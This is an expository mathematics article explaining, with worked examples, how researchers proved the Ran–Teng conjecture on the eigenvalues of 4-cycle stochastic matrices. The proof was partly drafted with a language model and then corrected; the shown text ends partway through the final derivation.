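# The ChatGPT-5.2 proof of the Ran–Teng conjecture: its structure and how it was checked

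## The conjecture and the matrices it concerns

The Ran–Teng conjecture, published in 2024 by the mathematicians André Ran and Z. E. Teng, concerns which complex numbers can be eigenvalues of a small family of probability tables. In February 2026, five researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) reported in *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs* (Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues, 2026) that ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking), a language model that OpenAI sells by subscription, had supplied most of the structure of a proof, which they had then corrected and completed. In May, four of the five published a self-contained proof in *On the Spectral Region of 4-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (Vagenende, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026).

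### Eigenvalues and the four-state cycle

A complex number λ = a + ib is a point in the plane, a units to the right of the origin and b units up. The number i is the point one unit straight up, and it satisfies i² = −1. The length of λ is |λ| = √(a² + b²), and its angle is measured from the positive horizontal axis to the line from the origin to λ. For example, 0.3 + 0.4i has length 0.5 and an angle of about 53°. When two complex numbers are multiplied, their lengths multiply and their angles add. A number is real if b = 0 and non-real otherwise. The conjugate of a + ib is a − ib, its mirror image across the horizontal axis.

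An eigenvalue of a square matrix A is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Av = λv. Applying A to that vector k times multiplies it by λᵏ, so eigenvalues matter when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. A matrix with real entries can have non-real eigenvalues, but they come in conjugate pairs, so it is enough to study the upper half of the complex plane.

The conjecture concerns row-stochastic matrices, which are square tables of non-negative numbers in which every row sums to 1. Row j lists the probabilities of going from state j to each of the states in one step of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The number 1 is always an eigenvalue of such a matrix A, because multiplying A by a vector of ones leaves the vector unchanged. No eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, because each entry of Av is a weighted average of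 the entries of the vector v, so its absolute value cannot exceed the largest absolute value among those entries.

A 4-cycle matrix is a row-stochastic matrix with four states in a fixed circle, in which each state either stays put or moves to the next:

```
      | α₁     1−α₁   0      0    |
A  =  | 0      α₂     1−α₂   0    |
      | 0      0      α₃     1−α₃ |
      | 1−α₄   0      0      α₄   |
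```

The chain has four states in a ring. At each step it either stays where it is or advances to the next state. The probability of staying depends only on the current state, and these four probabilities are the self-loop weights α₁ to α₄. In the May paper, each weight is at least 0 and less than 1, so the chain always moves on eventually.

Non-real eigenvalues show up in such a chain as damped oscillation. Let all four weights be 1/2 and put the token on square 1. The probability of finding it there after 0, 1, 2, … steps runs

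1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 3/16, 1/4, 9/32, 9/32, …

The probability drops below its long-run value of 1/4, reaches a low, then climbs back and overshoots. Vagenende and colleagues give the eigenvalues of any 4-cycle matrix whose weights all equal 1 − x as 1, 1 − 2x and the pair 1 − x ± ix. With x = 1/2, the pair is 0.5 ± 0.5i, which has length 0.707 and angle 45°. The angle sets the speed of the swing, here a full turn in eight steps. The length sets the damping, so over those eight steps the swing shrinks to 0.707⁸, or 1/16, of its size. A positive real eigenvalue below 1 would give decay with no swing, and a negative one would give a change of sign at every step.

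The conjecture concerns the spectral region of the 4-cycle matrices, which is the set of all complex numbers that are an eigenvalue of at least one matrix in the family. In everyday terms, this region describes the combinations of speed and damping that a ring of four squares can produce.

### Karpelevich's theorem, and what the zeros change

Andrei Kolmogorov posed the question for general row-stochastic matrices in 1938, according to *Demystifying the Karpelevič theorem* (Munger, Nickerson and Paparella, 2023), which notes that many authors misdate it to 1937. Dmitriev and Dynkin settled the small sizes in 1946 with a trigonometric method that the VUB proof draws on, and F. I. Karpelevich described the region for every size n in 1951.

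For n = 2, the region is the real interval from −1 to 1. For n = 3, it is the triangle with corners at 1 and the two non-real cube roots of 1, together with the real interval from −1 to −1/2. In general, the region touches the unit circle only at the points whose angle is a fraction p/q of a full turn with q at most n, and arcs join neighbouring points. Karpelevich's own statement is long. Ito later gave a version that describes each arc by a single polynomial equation with one parameter c, which runs from 0 to 1.

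For n = 4 the region is the Karpelevich region K₄. Its upper boundary touches the circle at 1, at i (a quarter turn), at the cube root of 1 with an angle of 120°, and at −1. Three arcs connect these points, and Ito's equations for them reduce to the following:

- from 1 to i: (t − 1 + c)⁴ = c⁴
- from i to the cube root: t⁴ − (1 − c)t − c = 0
- from the cube root to −1: (t² − 1 + c)² = c²t

Only the first arc matters below. The relevant solution of its equation is t = 1 − c + ic, so the arc is a straight segment. In the right half of the plane, K₄ is therefore the set of points with a + |b| ≤ 1.

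Karpelevich's proof has a reputation for being hard to follow; Munger and colleagues call its methods "at best, nebulous". Two of the VUB researchers, Verbeken and Ginis, have since given a self-contained proof by another route in *A proof of the Karpelevič theorem via invariant polygons* (2026). But nobody doubted the theorem, and it does not answer Ran and Teng's question.

It guarantees that each number in K₄ is an eigenvalue of some 4×4 row-stochastic matrix, but not necessarily of one with zeros in the right places. For example, consider the matrix whose first row is 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and whose other rows are the same numbers shifted one place to the right each time, wrapping round at the end. One of its eigenvalues is 0.2 + 0.6i − 0.1 − 0.1i = 0.1 + 0.5i. In this chain the token usually advances by one square, but it can also jump two squares or go back one. Without those last two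 moves, no choice of waiting probabilities yields the eigenvalue 0.1 + 0.5i.

A standard construction fails here too. The unrestricted regions are star-shaped about 0, as the survey *The NIEP* records: if a number belongs to the region, so does every point on the segment from it to 0. Verbeken and Ginis prove this by mixing the matrix with one whose rows all equal the chain's long-run distribution, which shrinks the eigenvalue without changing its angle. For a 4-cycle matrix, though, all long-run probabilities are positive, so the mixture has no zeros and is outside the family. Mixing with the identity matrix keeps the matrix in the family, because it raises only the self-loop weights, and it moves an eigenvalue straight towards 1. The restricted region is therefore star-shaped about 1, but it turns out not to be star-shaped about 0.

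Other restrictions reopen the question in the same way. One is to require the matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its columns as well as its rows sum to 1. In 1965 Perfect and Mirsky conjectured that the eigenvalue region for such matrices of size n is a union of regular polygons, one for each number of corners up to n. *New Results on the Doubly Stochastic Inverse Eigenvalue Problem* (Bouthat, 2026) reports that the conjecture is true up to n = 4 and that Mashreghi and Rivard showed in 2007 that it fails for n = 5. They used a one-parameter family of matrices whose eigenvalues leave the polygons only while the parameter lies between about 0.471 and 0.549. A random search could easily miss an exception of that size, so it is risky to guess the region from pictures.

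### What Ran and Teng conjectured

Ran and Teng came to the 4-cycle from a related and harder problem, which asks when a list of n numbers can be the complete set of eigenvalues of a non-negative matrix. Mathematicians have solved it only up to n = 4, according to *The Nonnegative Inverse Eigenvalue Problem* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from Washington State University. In *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in dimension three* (2024), Ran and Teng added the condition that certain entries must be zero. They fully analysed the 3×3 case and made, in the words of their abstract, "some remarks" on the four-dimensional case.

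Their results for three states make the four-state conjecture look less arbitrary. Ran's lecture slides on the joint work, *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in low dimensions*, include the ring of three squares. There the non-real eigenvalues a ± ib are the points that satisfy |b| ≤ (1 − a)/√3 and lie outside the circle of radius 1 around −1. (The slide for this case misprints the factor 1/√3 as √3; an earlier slide has it right.) The first condition is the edge of Karpelevich's triangle, and the second comes from the prescribed zeros in the matrix. If the token can wait on only one of the three squares, these eigenvalues lie on the circle itself.

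With four squares Ran and Teng found the same arrangement with a more complicated curve in place of the circle. They introduced the polynomial

G(a,b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b²

and the region R of all numbers a + ib in K₄ with a > 0 and G(a,b) > 0. Conjecture 20 of their paper is then short: for every irreducible 4-cycle matrix, the non-real eigenvalues lie in R. Irreducible means that the chain can get from any state to any other. In the form in which Verbeken and colleagues reproduce the conjecture, all four weights lie strictly between 0 and 1, and irreducibility is then automatic.

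To support the conjecture, Ran and Teng plotted the eigenvalues of 10,000 random 4-cycle matrices against the region R in the slides. They also proved that the matrices in which only one square makes the token wait have their non-real eigenvalues exactly on the curve G = 0, which makes the curve the right candidate for an edge. Neither the plot nor the proof rules out a matrix with an eigenvalue just across the curve. Given what happened to Perfect and Mirsky, the plot is decent evidence that R is roughly right, but rather weak evidence for the exact curve.

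### The theorem and the shape of the region

Vagenende and colleagues proved the following. A non-real number a + ib is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix if and only if

0 ≤ a, a + |b| ≤ 1 and G(a,|b|) ≥ 0.

The real eigenvalues fill the interval from −1 to 1. This takes only a few lines to prove, because the equal-weight matrices have the eigenvalue 1 − 2x, which covers the interval as x goes from 0 to 1.

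The theorem is stronger than the conjecture. Conjecture 20 states only that no non-real eigenvalue falls outside R, and the theorem adds the converse, that every point of R occurs as an eigenvalue. The converse was the easier half, and Ran and Teng had seen how its proof should go, since their slides already note that the segments from the curve to the point 1 fill out R. Nobody had yet proved that R contains all the non-real eigenvalues.

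The inequalities also differ slightly, being strict in the conjecture but not in the theorem, because the theorem allows weights of 0. A point lies on the curve G = 0 only if at least three of the four weights are 0. When all four are positive, G is strictly positive, as Ran and Teng conjectured.

The region is symmetric about the real axis, and its upper half lies inside the triangle with corners at 0, 1 and i. Its right boundary is the segment from 1 to i, and its left boundary is the part of the curve G = 0 that joins i to 0. The region excludes the part of the triangle between this curve and the vertical axis. The excluded part is widest at b ≈ 0.553, where the curve reaches a = 1/6, and every point of the triangle to the right of a = 1/6 belongs to the region. On the vertical axis, G(0,b) = b²(b² − 1), which is negative for 0 < b < 1, so the only non-real points of the region there are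 i and its conjugate. The curve leaves the origin at 60° to the real axis. At i it is tangent to the segment from 1 to i, and the region narrows to a cusp between the two.

Some of this is intuitive from how the token moves. It advances by at most one square per tick, so the swing cannot turn by more than 90° per step, which is the condition 0 ≤ a. The swing turns by exactly 90° per step only if the token never waits, and then there is no damping. Waiting both slows the swing and damps it. The bite consists of the combinations that would need a fast swing with too much damping, and every point in it has an angle above 60°. The formula for G gives the limit on damping at each angle, and I know of no way to read that limit off the board.

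Three test points illustrate the conditions. For 0.3 + 0.4i, b² + a² + a = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.3 = 0.55, whose square is 0.3025. Adding 2a² = 0.18 and subtracting b² = 0.16 gives G = 0.3225. The same calculation applies to the other two points.

| Point | Length | Angle | a + b | G(a,b) | Eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.4i | 0.500 | 53.1° | 0.70 | 0.3225 | yes |
| 0.1 + 0.5i | 0.510 | 78.7° | 0.60 | −0.1004 | no |
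| 0.1 + 0.88i | 0.886 | 83.5° | 0.98 | 0.0278 | yes, narrowly |

The first two points are almost the same distance from the origin, so they represent almost the same damping, but the second would require a much faster oscillation. The second point is the eigenvalue of the matrix with the extra jumps, and its a + b is well below 1, so Karpelevich's theorem alone cannot exclude it. The third point has the same real part as the second and lies in the cusp near i. On the line a = 0.1, the region contains the points with b up to about 0.209 and those with b between about 0.858 and 0.9.

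## Turning the eigenvalue equation into a condition on four angles

The proof must show that no choice of the four self-loop weights gives an eigenvalue such as 0.1 + 0.5i. It does this by replacing the weights with four angles, as Dmitriev and Dynkin did in 1946. As before, it is enough to consider λ = a + ib with b > 0.

### The product equation

For a 4-cycle matrix, the equation Av = λv consists of four row equations. After collecting terms they read:

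(λ − α₁)v₁ = (1 − α₁)v₂
(λ − α₂)v₂ = (1 − α₂)v₃
(λ − α₃)v₃ = (1 − α₃)v₄
(λ − α₄)v₄ = (1 − α₄)v₁

No entry of v can be zero. If v₁ were 0, the left side of the first equation would be 0, and since 1 − α₁ is positive, v₂ would also be 0. The second equation would then make v₃ zero, and the third would make v₄ zero. Then v would be the zero vector, which is not an eigenvector. The same argument works starting from any other entry on the ring.

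Now multiply the four equations together. Both sides contain the factor v₁v₂v₃v₄, and since it is not zero it cancels:

(λ − α₁)(λ − α₂)(λ − α₃)(λ − α₄) = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)(1 − α₄)

The eigenvector has disappeared, and what remains relates λ directly to the weights. The argument also runs backwards. Suppose the product equation holds. Set v₁ = 1, read off v₂ from the first row equation, v₃ from the second and v₄ from the third. The fourth row equation is then just the product equation again, so v is an eigenvector. (The later drafts that Verbeken and colleagues print also require λ to differ from all four weights. A non-real λ always does, and the condition is not needed anyway, since v₁ = 1 already makes the vector non-zero.)

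The matrix whose weights all equal 1/2 gives a quick check. It has the eigenvalue 0.5 + 0.5i, so each factor on the left is 0.5i, and (0.5i)⁴ = 1/16. The right side is (1/2)⁴, which is also 1/16.

Verbeken and Ginis (2026), in *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices*, get the same equation for a ring of any size from the determinant of λI − A, which is zero exactly when λ is an eigenvalue. A determinant is a sum of signed products, each with one entry from every row and every column. In a ring, a nonzero product that uses the "move on" entry in one row must also use it in the next, and so in every row. For a ring of four, only two products can therefore be nonzero, one made of the four diagonal entries and one made of the four "move on" entries, and these give the two sides of the equation. Requiring every weight to be below 1 excludes no non-real eigenvalues. If some weight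 were 1, the right side would be 0, so λ would have to equal one of the weights and would be real.

### From weights to angles

The next step is a change of notation. Let z = λ − 1 and tₖ = 1 − αₖ, so that tₖ is the probability of moving on from state k. It can be 1 but not 0. Since λ − αₖ = z + tₖ, the product equation becomes

(z + t₁)(z + t₂)(z + t₃)(z + t₄) = t₁t₂t₃t₄

Each factor on the left is an arrow in the complex plane from the point αₖ on the real axis to λ. The proof describes this arrow by its angle uₖ. When the weight is 0, the arrow starts at the origin, so uₖ is the angle of λ, denoted m. As the weight grows, the starting point moves to the right and uₖ increases. When the weight reaches 1, uₖ is the angle of λ − 1, denoted M.

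The formulas come from a right-angled triangle. The arrow z + t has height b and horizontal part a − 1 + t. If its length is r and its angle is u, then r sin u = b and r cos u = a − 1 + t. The first equation gives the length, and dividing the second by the first gives t:

|z + t| = b / sin u
t = b cot u + 1 − a

Here cot u means cos u / sin u. All the arrows have the same height, so the angle alone determines both the length and t.

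We still need to find which angles are allowed. As u increases from 0 to 180°, cot u falls steadily from +∞ to −∞, so each t corresponds to exactly one angle, and a larger t to a smaller angle. (The cotangent is safer here than the arctangent in the drafts, which gives the wrong angle when the arrow leans left.) At t = 1 the angle is m, and as t decreases towards 0 the angle increases towards M without reaching it. So t lies in (0, 1] exactly when u lies in [m, M), where the square bracket includes the endpoint and the round one excludes it.

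For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, a weight of 0 gives an angle of 53.1°. A weight of 0.3 gives 90°, because λ is then directly above the starting point, and a weight of 0.7 gives 135°. As the weight approaches 1, the angle approaches 150.3°. In general, the angle is under 90° for weights below a and over 90° for weights above it.

### One equation becomes two

Since angles add and lengths multiply, the product equation splits into one condition on the angles and one on the lengths.

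The right side, t₁t₂t₃t₄, is a positive real number, so the four angles on the left must add up to a whole number of full turns. In radians, where a half turn is π, each angle lies strictly between 0 and π, so the sum lies strictly between 0 and 4π. The only multiple of 2π in that range is 2π itself:

u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ = 2π

A ring of four states is the largest for which the sum of the angles has only one possible value. With five states the sum could be 2π or 4π, and for larger rings Verbeken and Ginis have to combine several such cases.

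They also point out that the sum is the total angle through which the eigenvector's entries turn around the ring. The row equations give vₖ₊₁/vₖ = (λ − αₖ)/(1 − αₖ), and the angle of this ratio is uₖ, so the entries turn by u₁, then u₂, and so on, making exactly one full turn. When all the weights are 1/2, the eigenvector is (1, i, −1, −i), so each of the four turns is a quarter turn.

The condition on the lengths is that |z + t₁||z + t₂||z + t₃||z + t₄| = t₁t₂t₃t₄. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so it is natural to define

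F(u) = log|z + t| − log t = log(b / sin u) − log(b cot u + 1 − a)

where t is the value that belongs to the angle u. The condition on the lengths then becomes

F(u₁) + F(u₂) + F(u₃) + F(u₄) = 0

F compares the distance from the weight to λ, which is |z + t|, with the distance from the weight to 1, which is t. It is negative when the weight is closer to λ and positive when it is closer to 1. These contributions must cancel over the four weights.

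The formula for F looks as if it depends on a and b separately, but Verbeken and Ginis simplify it to

F(u) = log( sin M / sin(M − u) )

To see this, write 1 − a as −b cot M. Then t = b(cot u − cot M) = b sin(M − u) / (sin u sin M), and both b and sin u cancel against the length b / sin u. So F depends on λ only through M, which means that two points on the same ray from 1 have the same F. The angle m only sets the lower end of the range of angles.

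### Lemma 1

Verbeken and colleagues call the result of all this Lemma 1. It states that a non-real λ with b > 0 satisfies the product equation for some t₁, …, t₄ in (0, 1] if and only if there are four angles u₁, …, u₄ in [m, M) such that

- the angles add up to 2π, and
- the four values of F add up to 0.

The steps above go from the weights to the angles. Conversely, any four angles that satisfy both conditions give four numbers tₖ = b cot uₖ + 1 − a, each in (0, 1] because each angle lies in [m, M). The product of the four complex numbers z + tₖ has angle 2π, so it is a positive real number, and by the second condition its absolute value is t₁t₂t₃t₄. The product equation therefore holds, and the weights 1 − tₖ give a 4-cycle matrix with eigenvalue λ.

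For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i again, one choice is three angles of about 71.1° and one of about 146.6°, which add up to 360° before rounding. F is about −0.683 at each of the three smaller angles and about 2.048 at the large one, so the four values sum to zero up to rounding. The formula αₖ = a − b cot uₖ converts the angles back to weights of about 0.163 three times and 0.906 once. So 0.3 + 0.4i is an eigenvalue of a chain that usually moves on from three of its squares but usually stays on the fourth for a long time.

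Two more definitions put the lemma in the form that the rest of the proof uses. P is the set of all quadruples (u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) with every angle in [m, M) and with sum 2π. Ψ is the function on P that adds up the four values of F:

Ψ(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) = F(u₁) + F(u₂) + F(u₃) + F(u₄)

Vagenende and colleagues state that λ is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix exactly when P is not empty and Ψ takes the value 0 somewhere on P.

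### The bounds on the real part

The first of the three conditions in the theorem follows at once, without any use of F. Four angles that add up to 2π have an average of π/2, or 90°. All of them are at least m and all of them are below M, so

m ≤ π/2 < M

Since m is the angle of λ, the first inequality means that λ does not lie to the left of the vertical axis, so a ≥ 0. Since M is the angle of λ − 1, the second inequality means that λ − 1 lies to the left of this axis, so a < 1. Conversely, if 0 ≤ a < 1, then four right angles belong to P. So P is non-empty exactly for these values of a.

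The upper bound is expected, because no eigenvalue has length above 1. The lower bound is more useful, and it confirms the earlier remark that the swing cannot turn by more than 90° per step. Each move from one state to the next turns the eigenvector by at least m, so if m were more than 90°, four moves would exceed the single full turn that the angles allow.

Because the four angles average 90°, at least one must be 90° or less and at least one must be 90° or more. Angles below 90° come from self-loop weights below a, and angles above 90° come from weights above a. So a, the real part of a non-real eigenvalue, always lies between the matrix's smallest and largest self-loop weights. In the example above, 0.3 lies between 0.163 and 0.906.

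For the three test points the angles are as follows.

| Point | m | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.4i | 53.1° | 150.3° |
| 0.1 + 0.5i | 78.7° | 150.9° |
| 0.1 + 0.88i | 83.5° | 135.6° |

All three ranges contain 90°, so the bounds on a do not exclude any of these points. Even for 0.1 + 0.5i, which is not an eigenvalue, many allowed quadruples have the right sum, so the condition on F must exclude it. For example, the angles 80°, 80°, 80° and 120° are all allowed and add up to 360°, but they give Ψ ≈ −2.05. This example alone does not rule out the other quadruples.

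### What the change of variables gains

For a fixed λ, the original problem has four unknown weights and one complex equation, which amounts to two real equations in which all four unknowns are multiplied together. In the new variables, the first equation constrains the sum of the four angles, and the second constrains the sum of the same function F applied to each angle. The two formulations are equivalent because Lemma 1 holds in both directions.

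The quadruples whose angles all lie in [m, M) form a four-dimensional box, and P is the flat slice of that box where the condition on the sum also holds. The line segment between any two quadruples in P therefore stays in P. Ψ varies continuously along that segment, so it takes every value between its values at the two ends. The values of Ψ on P therefore form a single interval, and if Ψ is negative at one quadruple in P and positive at another, it is 0 somewhere in P.

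To decide whether λ is an eigenvalue, it is enough to know how low and how high Ψ can go on P, and whether 0 lies in between. This makes the problem manageable, because there is no need to find the quadruples at which Ψ equals 0, which can form an awkward set. Verbeken and Ginis note that in some cases they are just a few isolated points.

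## The smallest and largest values the angle sum can take

Ψ is the sum of F over the four angles, so its range depends on the shape of F and on how far apart the angles can be. Because F is strictly convex, Jensen's inequality gives the smallest value of the sum and Karamata's inequality gives the largest.

### F is strictly convex

A function is convex if its graph curves upwards like a cup, so that the straight chord between two points of the graph never passes below the graph. It is strictly convex if the chord lies above the graph everywhere between its two ends. A positive second derivative guarantees this, because the slope then keeps increasing. Vagenende and colleagues give the second derivative of F as

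F″(u) = ((a − 1)² + b²) / (t(u)² sin²u)

The numerator is the squared distance from λ to 1, which is positive because λ is not real. The denominator is positive because t(u) and sin u are both positive for every u in [m, M).

The third of the four drafts that Verbeken and colleagues print derives this formula from the cotangent form of F, which takes a lot of quotient-rule algebra. Verbeken and Ginis show a quicker derivation from the simplified form F(u) = log(sin M / sin(M − u)), whose first derivative is cot(M − u) and whose second is 1/sin²(M − u). The two results agree because t(u) sin u equals |λ − 1| sin(M − u).

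(The May paper states the convexity for all angles between 0 and π. F exists only below M, where t(u) is positive, but the proof never uses it anywhere else.)

F can decrease over part of the range, because its slope, cot(M − u), is negative when u is more than 90° below M. For 0.3 + 0.4i, F falls slightly between 53.1° and 60.3°, then rises more and more steeply towards M. Neither of the two inequalities requires F to be increasing.

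### The smallest value and the right boundary

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average of the inputs. For the square function and the inputs 1 and 3, the average of the squares is 5, which is greater than 4, the square of the average.

For four angles that add up to 2π, the average is always π/2. Draw the tangent to the graph of F at π/2 and let s be its slope. A convex graph never passes below its tangents, so each of the four angles satisfies

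F(uₖ) ≥ F(π/2) + s(uₖ − π/2)

Now add the four inequalities. The differences uₖ − π/2 cancel, because the angles average π/2, and what remains is

Ψ(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) ≥ 4F(π/2)

The quadruple of four right angles is in P whenever P is non-empty, so Ψ takes this value. F is strictly convex, so it touches the tangent only at π/2, and no other quadruple gives the minimum.

The value itself is easy to read off. An angle of π/2 corresponds to a self-loop weight of a, the point on the real axis directly below λ. The distance from there to λ is b and the distance to 1 is 1 − a, so F(π/2) = log(b/(1 − a)) and the minimum of Ψ is

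4 log( b / (1 − a) )

If this number is positive, Ψ is positive everywhere on P and cannot be 0. An eigenvalue therefore needs b/(1 − a) ≤ 1, or equivalently a + b ≤ 1. For eigenvalues in the lower half of the plane, |b| replaces b. The resulting inequality, a + |b| ≤ 1, is the second condition of the theorem and gives the right boundary of the region.

Karpelevich's 1951 theorem already implies the condition, but this proof takes half a page and does not rely on that theorem. On the segment from 1 to i, where a + b = 1, the minimum is 0, and by strict convexity it is attained only when all four angles are right angles. So each non-real point of that segment is an eigenvalue of only one 4-cycle matrix, the one whose four weights all equal a.

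For the three test points, the minima are about −2.24, −2.35 and −0.090. The last is close to zero because 0.1 + 0.88i lies just inside the segment. All three are negative, so this condition excludes none of the points, and the outcome for each depends on the largest value of Ψ.

### Majorization and Karamata's inequality

If equal angles minimize Ψ, unequal angles should make it large. Proving this requires a precise way to compare how unequal two lists of angles are.

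Majorization is a way to compare two lists of numbers that have the same length and the same total. With both lists sorted from largest to smallest, the first majorizes the second if each of its running totals is at least as large as the corresponding running total of the second. For example, (7, 1, 1, 1) majorizes (4, 3, 2, 1) because their running totals are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 4, 7, 9, 10. Some pairs are not comparable. The running totals of (6, 2, 2, 0) are 6, 8, 10, 10 and those of (5, 5, 0, 0) are 5, 10, 10, 10, so neither list majorizes the other.

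Karamata's inequality states that if one list majorizes another, then the sum of a convex function over the first list is at least its sum over the second. If the function is strictly convex, the sums are equal only when the lists contain the same numbers in some order. For example, (7, 1, 1, 1) majorizes (4, 3, 2, 1), and their sums of squares are 52 and 30.

Moving amounts from smaller entries to larger ones turns the second list into the first. Moving 2 from the second entry to the first gives (6, 1, 2, 1), with a sum of squares of 42, and then moving 1 from the third entry to the first gives (7, 1, 1, 1). Each move raises the sum because a convex function gains more at the larger entry than it loses at the smaller one. Jensen's inequality is a special case, because every list majorizes the list of the same length and total whose entries are all equal.

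For the angles, the most unequal choice is easy to guess. Each of them must be at least m, which uses up 4m of the total and leaves 2π − 4m to distribute. Putting all of this excess into one angle gives the quadruple (U, m, m, m), where

U = 2π − 3m

This quadruple is in P only if U is below M. That holds exactly when 3m + M > 2π, so the proof splits into two cases.

### If 3m + M ≤ 2π, Ψ has no upper limit

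In this case, the excess is too large to fit in one angle, so one angle can be made as close to M as we like, and F grows without bound near M. This is Lemma 2 of the February paper.

Let u₄ be slightly below M and give the other three angles equal shares of the rest:

u₁ = u₂ = u₃ = (2π − u₄)/3

The sum is 2π by construction, so we only need to check that the three equal angles lie in [m, M). They are at least m because u₄ < M gives u₁ > (2π − M)/3, which is at least m by the assumption 3m + M ≤ 2π. They are below M if u₄ > 2π − 3M. Since M > π/2, we have 2π − 3M < M, so this inequality holds for every u₄ close enough to M. The restriction to u₄ close to M is needed, and the early drafts went wrong at this point.

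As u₄ approaches M, the weight α₄ approaches 1 and t(u₄) approaches 0. The distance from the weight to λ stays bounded away from zero, so F(u₄) = log|z + t(u₄)| − log t(u₄) grows without limit. The other three angles approach (2π − M)/3, which lies in [m, M), so their F-values approach a finite limit and the sum grows without limit.

The first test point, 0.3 + 0.4i, is in this case because its 3m + M is about 310°. If u₄ is 1° below M, Ψ is about 1.29. At 0.1° below M it is about 3.59, and at 0.01° about 5.89. Each tenfold reduction of the gap adds roughly log 10, or 2.3. In the chain, three states have a self-loop weight of about 0.15, and the token stays on the fourth for longer as the gap shrinks. No single matrix gives an infinite Ψ, but the argument only needs Ψ to be positive somewhere.

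This case covers a large part of the plane. M is always less than 180°, so 3m + M can exceed 360° only if m is more than 60°. Ψ has no upper limit for a point whose angle is 60° or less. This is why every point that the curve G = 0 cuts out of the triangle has an angle above 60°.

### The tight regime: 3m + M > 2π

If 3m + M is greater than 2π, the excess fits into a single angle with room to spare. Verbeken and colleagues call this the tight regime. Their Lemma 3 states that Ψ then has a finite maximum,

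max Ψ = 3F(m) + F(U)

and that only (U, m, m, m) and its rearrangements reach it.

First, U is an allowed angle. It is below M by assumption, and since m is at most π/2, U is at least 2π − 3π/2 = π/2, which is at least m. Now take any quadruple in P and sort it so that v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ ≥ v₄. Every angle is at least m and the total is 2π, so

- v₁ = 2π − (v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ≤ 2π − 3m = U
- v₁ + v₂ = 2π − (v₃ + v₄) ≤ 2π − 2m = U + m
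- v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 2π − v₄ ≤ 2π − m = U + 2m

The right-hand sides are the running totals of (U, m, m, m), so this quadruple majorizes every other one in P. The bound then follows from Karamata's inequality, and the equality condition shows that no other angles reach it.

The first of these inequalities also shows that all four angles lie in [m, U], where U < M. This interval includes both its ends, so a continuous function on the quadruples from it with sum 2π always has a maximum. The original range [m, M) excludes its upper end, so a continuous function on it need not have a largest value, just as there is no largest number below 1, and in the previous case Ψ has none.

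Both VUB papers use this fact to show that a maximum exists before they identify it. This step is not strictly necessary, because Karamata's inequality bounds Ψ at every quadruple and (U, m, m, m) attains the bound. The argument does require U < M, since otherwise (U, m, m, m) would not belong to P and F(U) would not exist.

Verbeken and Ginis get the same maximum without Karamata's inequality. In essence, they describe a quadruple by the share wₖ of the excess that each angle receives, so that the four shares add up to 1. Then uₖ = wₖU + (1 − wₖ)m, and since the graph of F lies on or below its chord from m to U,

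F(uₖ) ≤ wₖF(U) + (1 − wₖ)F(m)

Adding the four inequalities gives Ψ ≤ F(U) + 3F(m). This argument is shorter and uses only the definition of convexity, so it is probably easier to check.

At the point 0.1 + 0.5i, concentrating the excess raises Ψ. Here m is 78.7°, which leaves about 45.2° to distribute among the four angles. Dividing the excess equally gives four right angles and Ψ ≈ −2.35. Splitting it between two angles gives two of 101.3° and two of 78.7°, with Ψ ≈ −2.25. Putting all of it into one angle gives one of 123.9° and three of 78.7°, with Ψ ≈ −1.95, and by Lemma 3 no other choice gives a larger value.

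An angle of m corresponds to a weight of 0, so the angle sum is largest for a chain in which the token can wait on at most one square. It is smallest for a chain in which the token waits with the same probability on all four squares. Ran and Teng had already placed the non-real eigenvalues of chains with at most one waiting square on the curve G = 0, and the formula for the maximum leads to that curve.

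On the vertical axis, m is exactly 90°, so there is no excess to distribute and P contains only the four right angles. Ψ therefore has the single value 4 log b, which is 0 only at the point i.

### The range of Ψ for the test points

Since the values of Ψ on P form an interval, its two ends determine the whole range:

- if 3m + M ≤ 2π, Ψ takes every value from 4F(π/2) upwards
- if 3m + M > 2π, Ψ takes every value from 4F(π/2) to 3F(m) + F(U)

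| Point | 3m + M | U | Smallest Ψ | Largest Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.4i | 310° | – | −2.24 | no upper limit |
| 0.1 + 0.5i | 387° | 123.9° | −2.35 | −1.95 |
| 0.1 + 0.88i | 386° | 109.4° | −0.090 | 0.096 |

The first and third ranges contain 0, so 0.3 + 0.4i and 0.1 + 0.88i are eigenvalues of 4-cycle matrices. For 0.1 + 0.5i, Ψ is at most −1.95 whatever the four self-loop weights are, so no 4-cycle matrix has this eigenvalue.

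## From the largest value to the conjectured curve

In the tight regime, the largest value of Ψ is 3F(m) + F(U), where U = 2π − 3m. The conjecture is about a and b, so the next step is to rewrite this maximum without angles.

### The maximum in terms of a and b

The first term is easy to compute because the angle m corresponds to a self-loop weight of 0. The distance from 0 to λ is |λ| and the distance from 0 to 1 is 1, so F(m) = log|λ|.

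For F(U) we need λ³. Cubing a complex number triples its angle, so λ³ has angle 3m and length |λ|³. Multiplying out (a + ib)³ gives

λ³ = a(a² − 3b²) + i·b(3a² − b²)

The angles U and −3m differ by a full turn, so U is the angle of the conjugate of λ³, which has the same real part and the opposite imaginary part:

cos U = a(a² − 3b²) / |λ|³
sin U = b(b² − 3a²) / |λ|³

The factor b² − 3a² is positive in the tight regime, because m is above 60° there and b is then greater than √3·a. We can therefore divide by this factor. The distance from the weight to λ is b/sin U, and its distance to 1 is t(U) = b cot U + 1 − a, so

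b / sin U = |λ|³ / (b² − 3a²)
t(U) = N / (b² − 3a²), with N = 4a³ − 3a² − 4ab² + b²

F(U) is the logarithm of the first distance divided by the second. The denominators cancel, which leaves F(U) = log(|λ|³/N) and

max Ψ = 3 log|λ| + log(|λ|³/N) = log(|λ|⁶/N)

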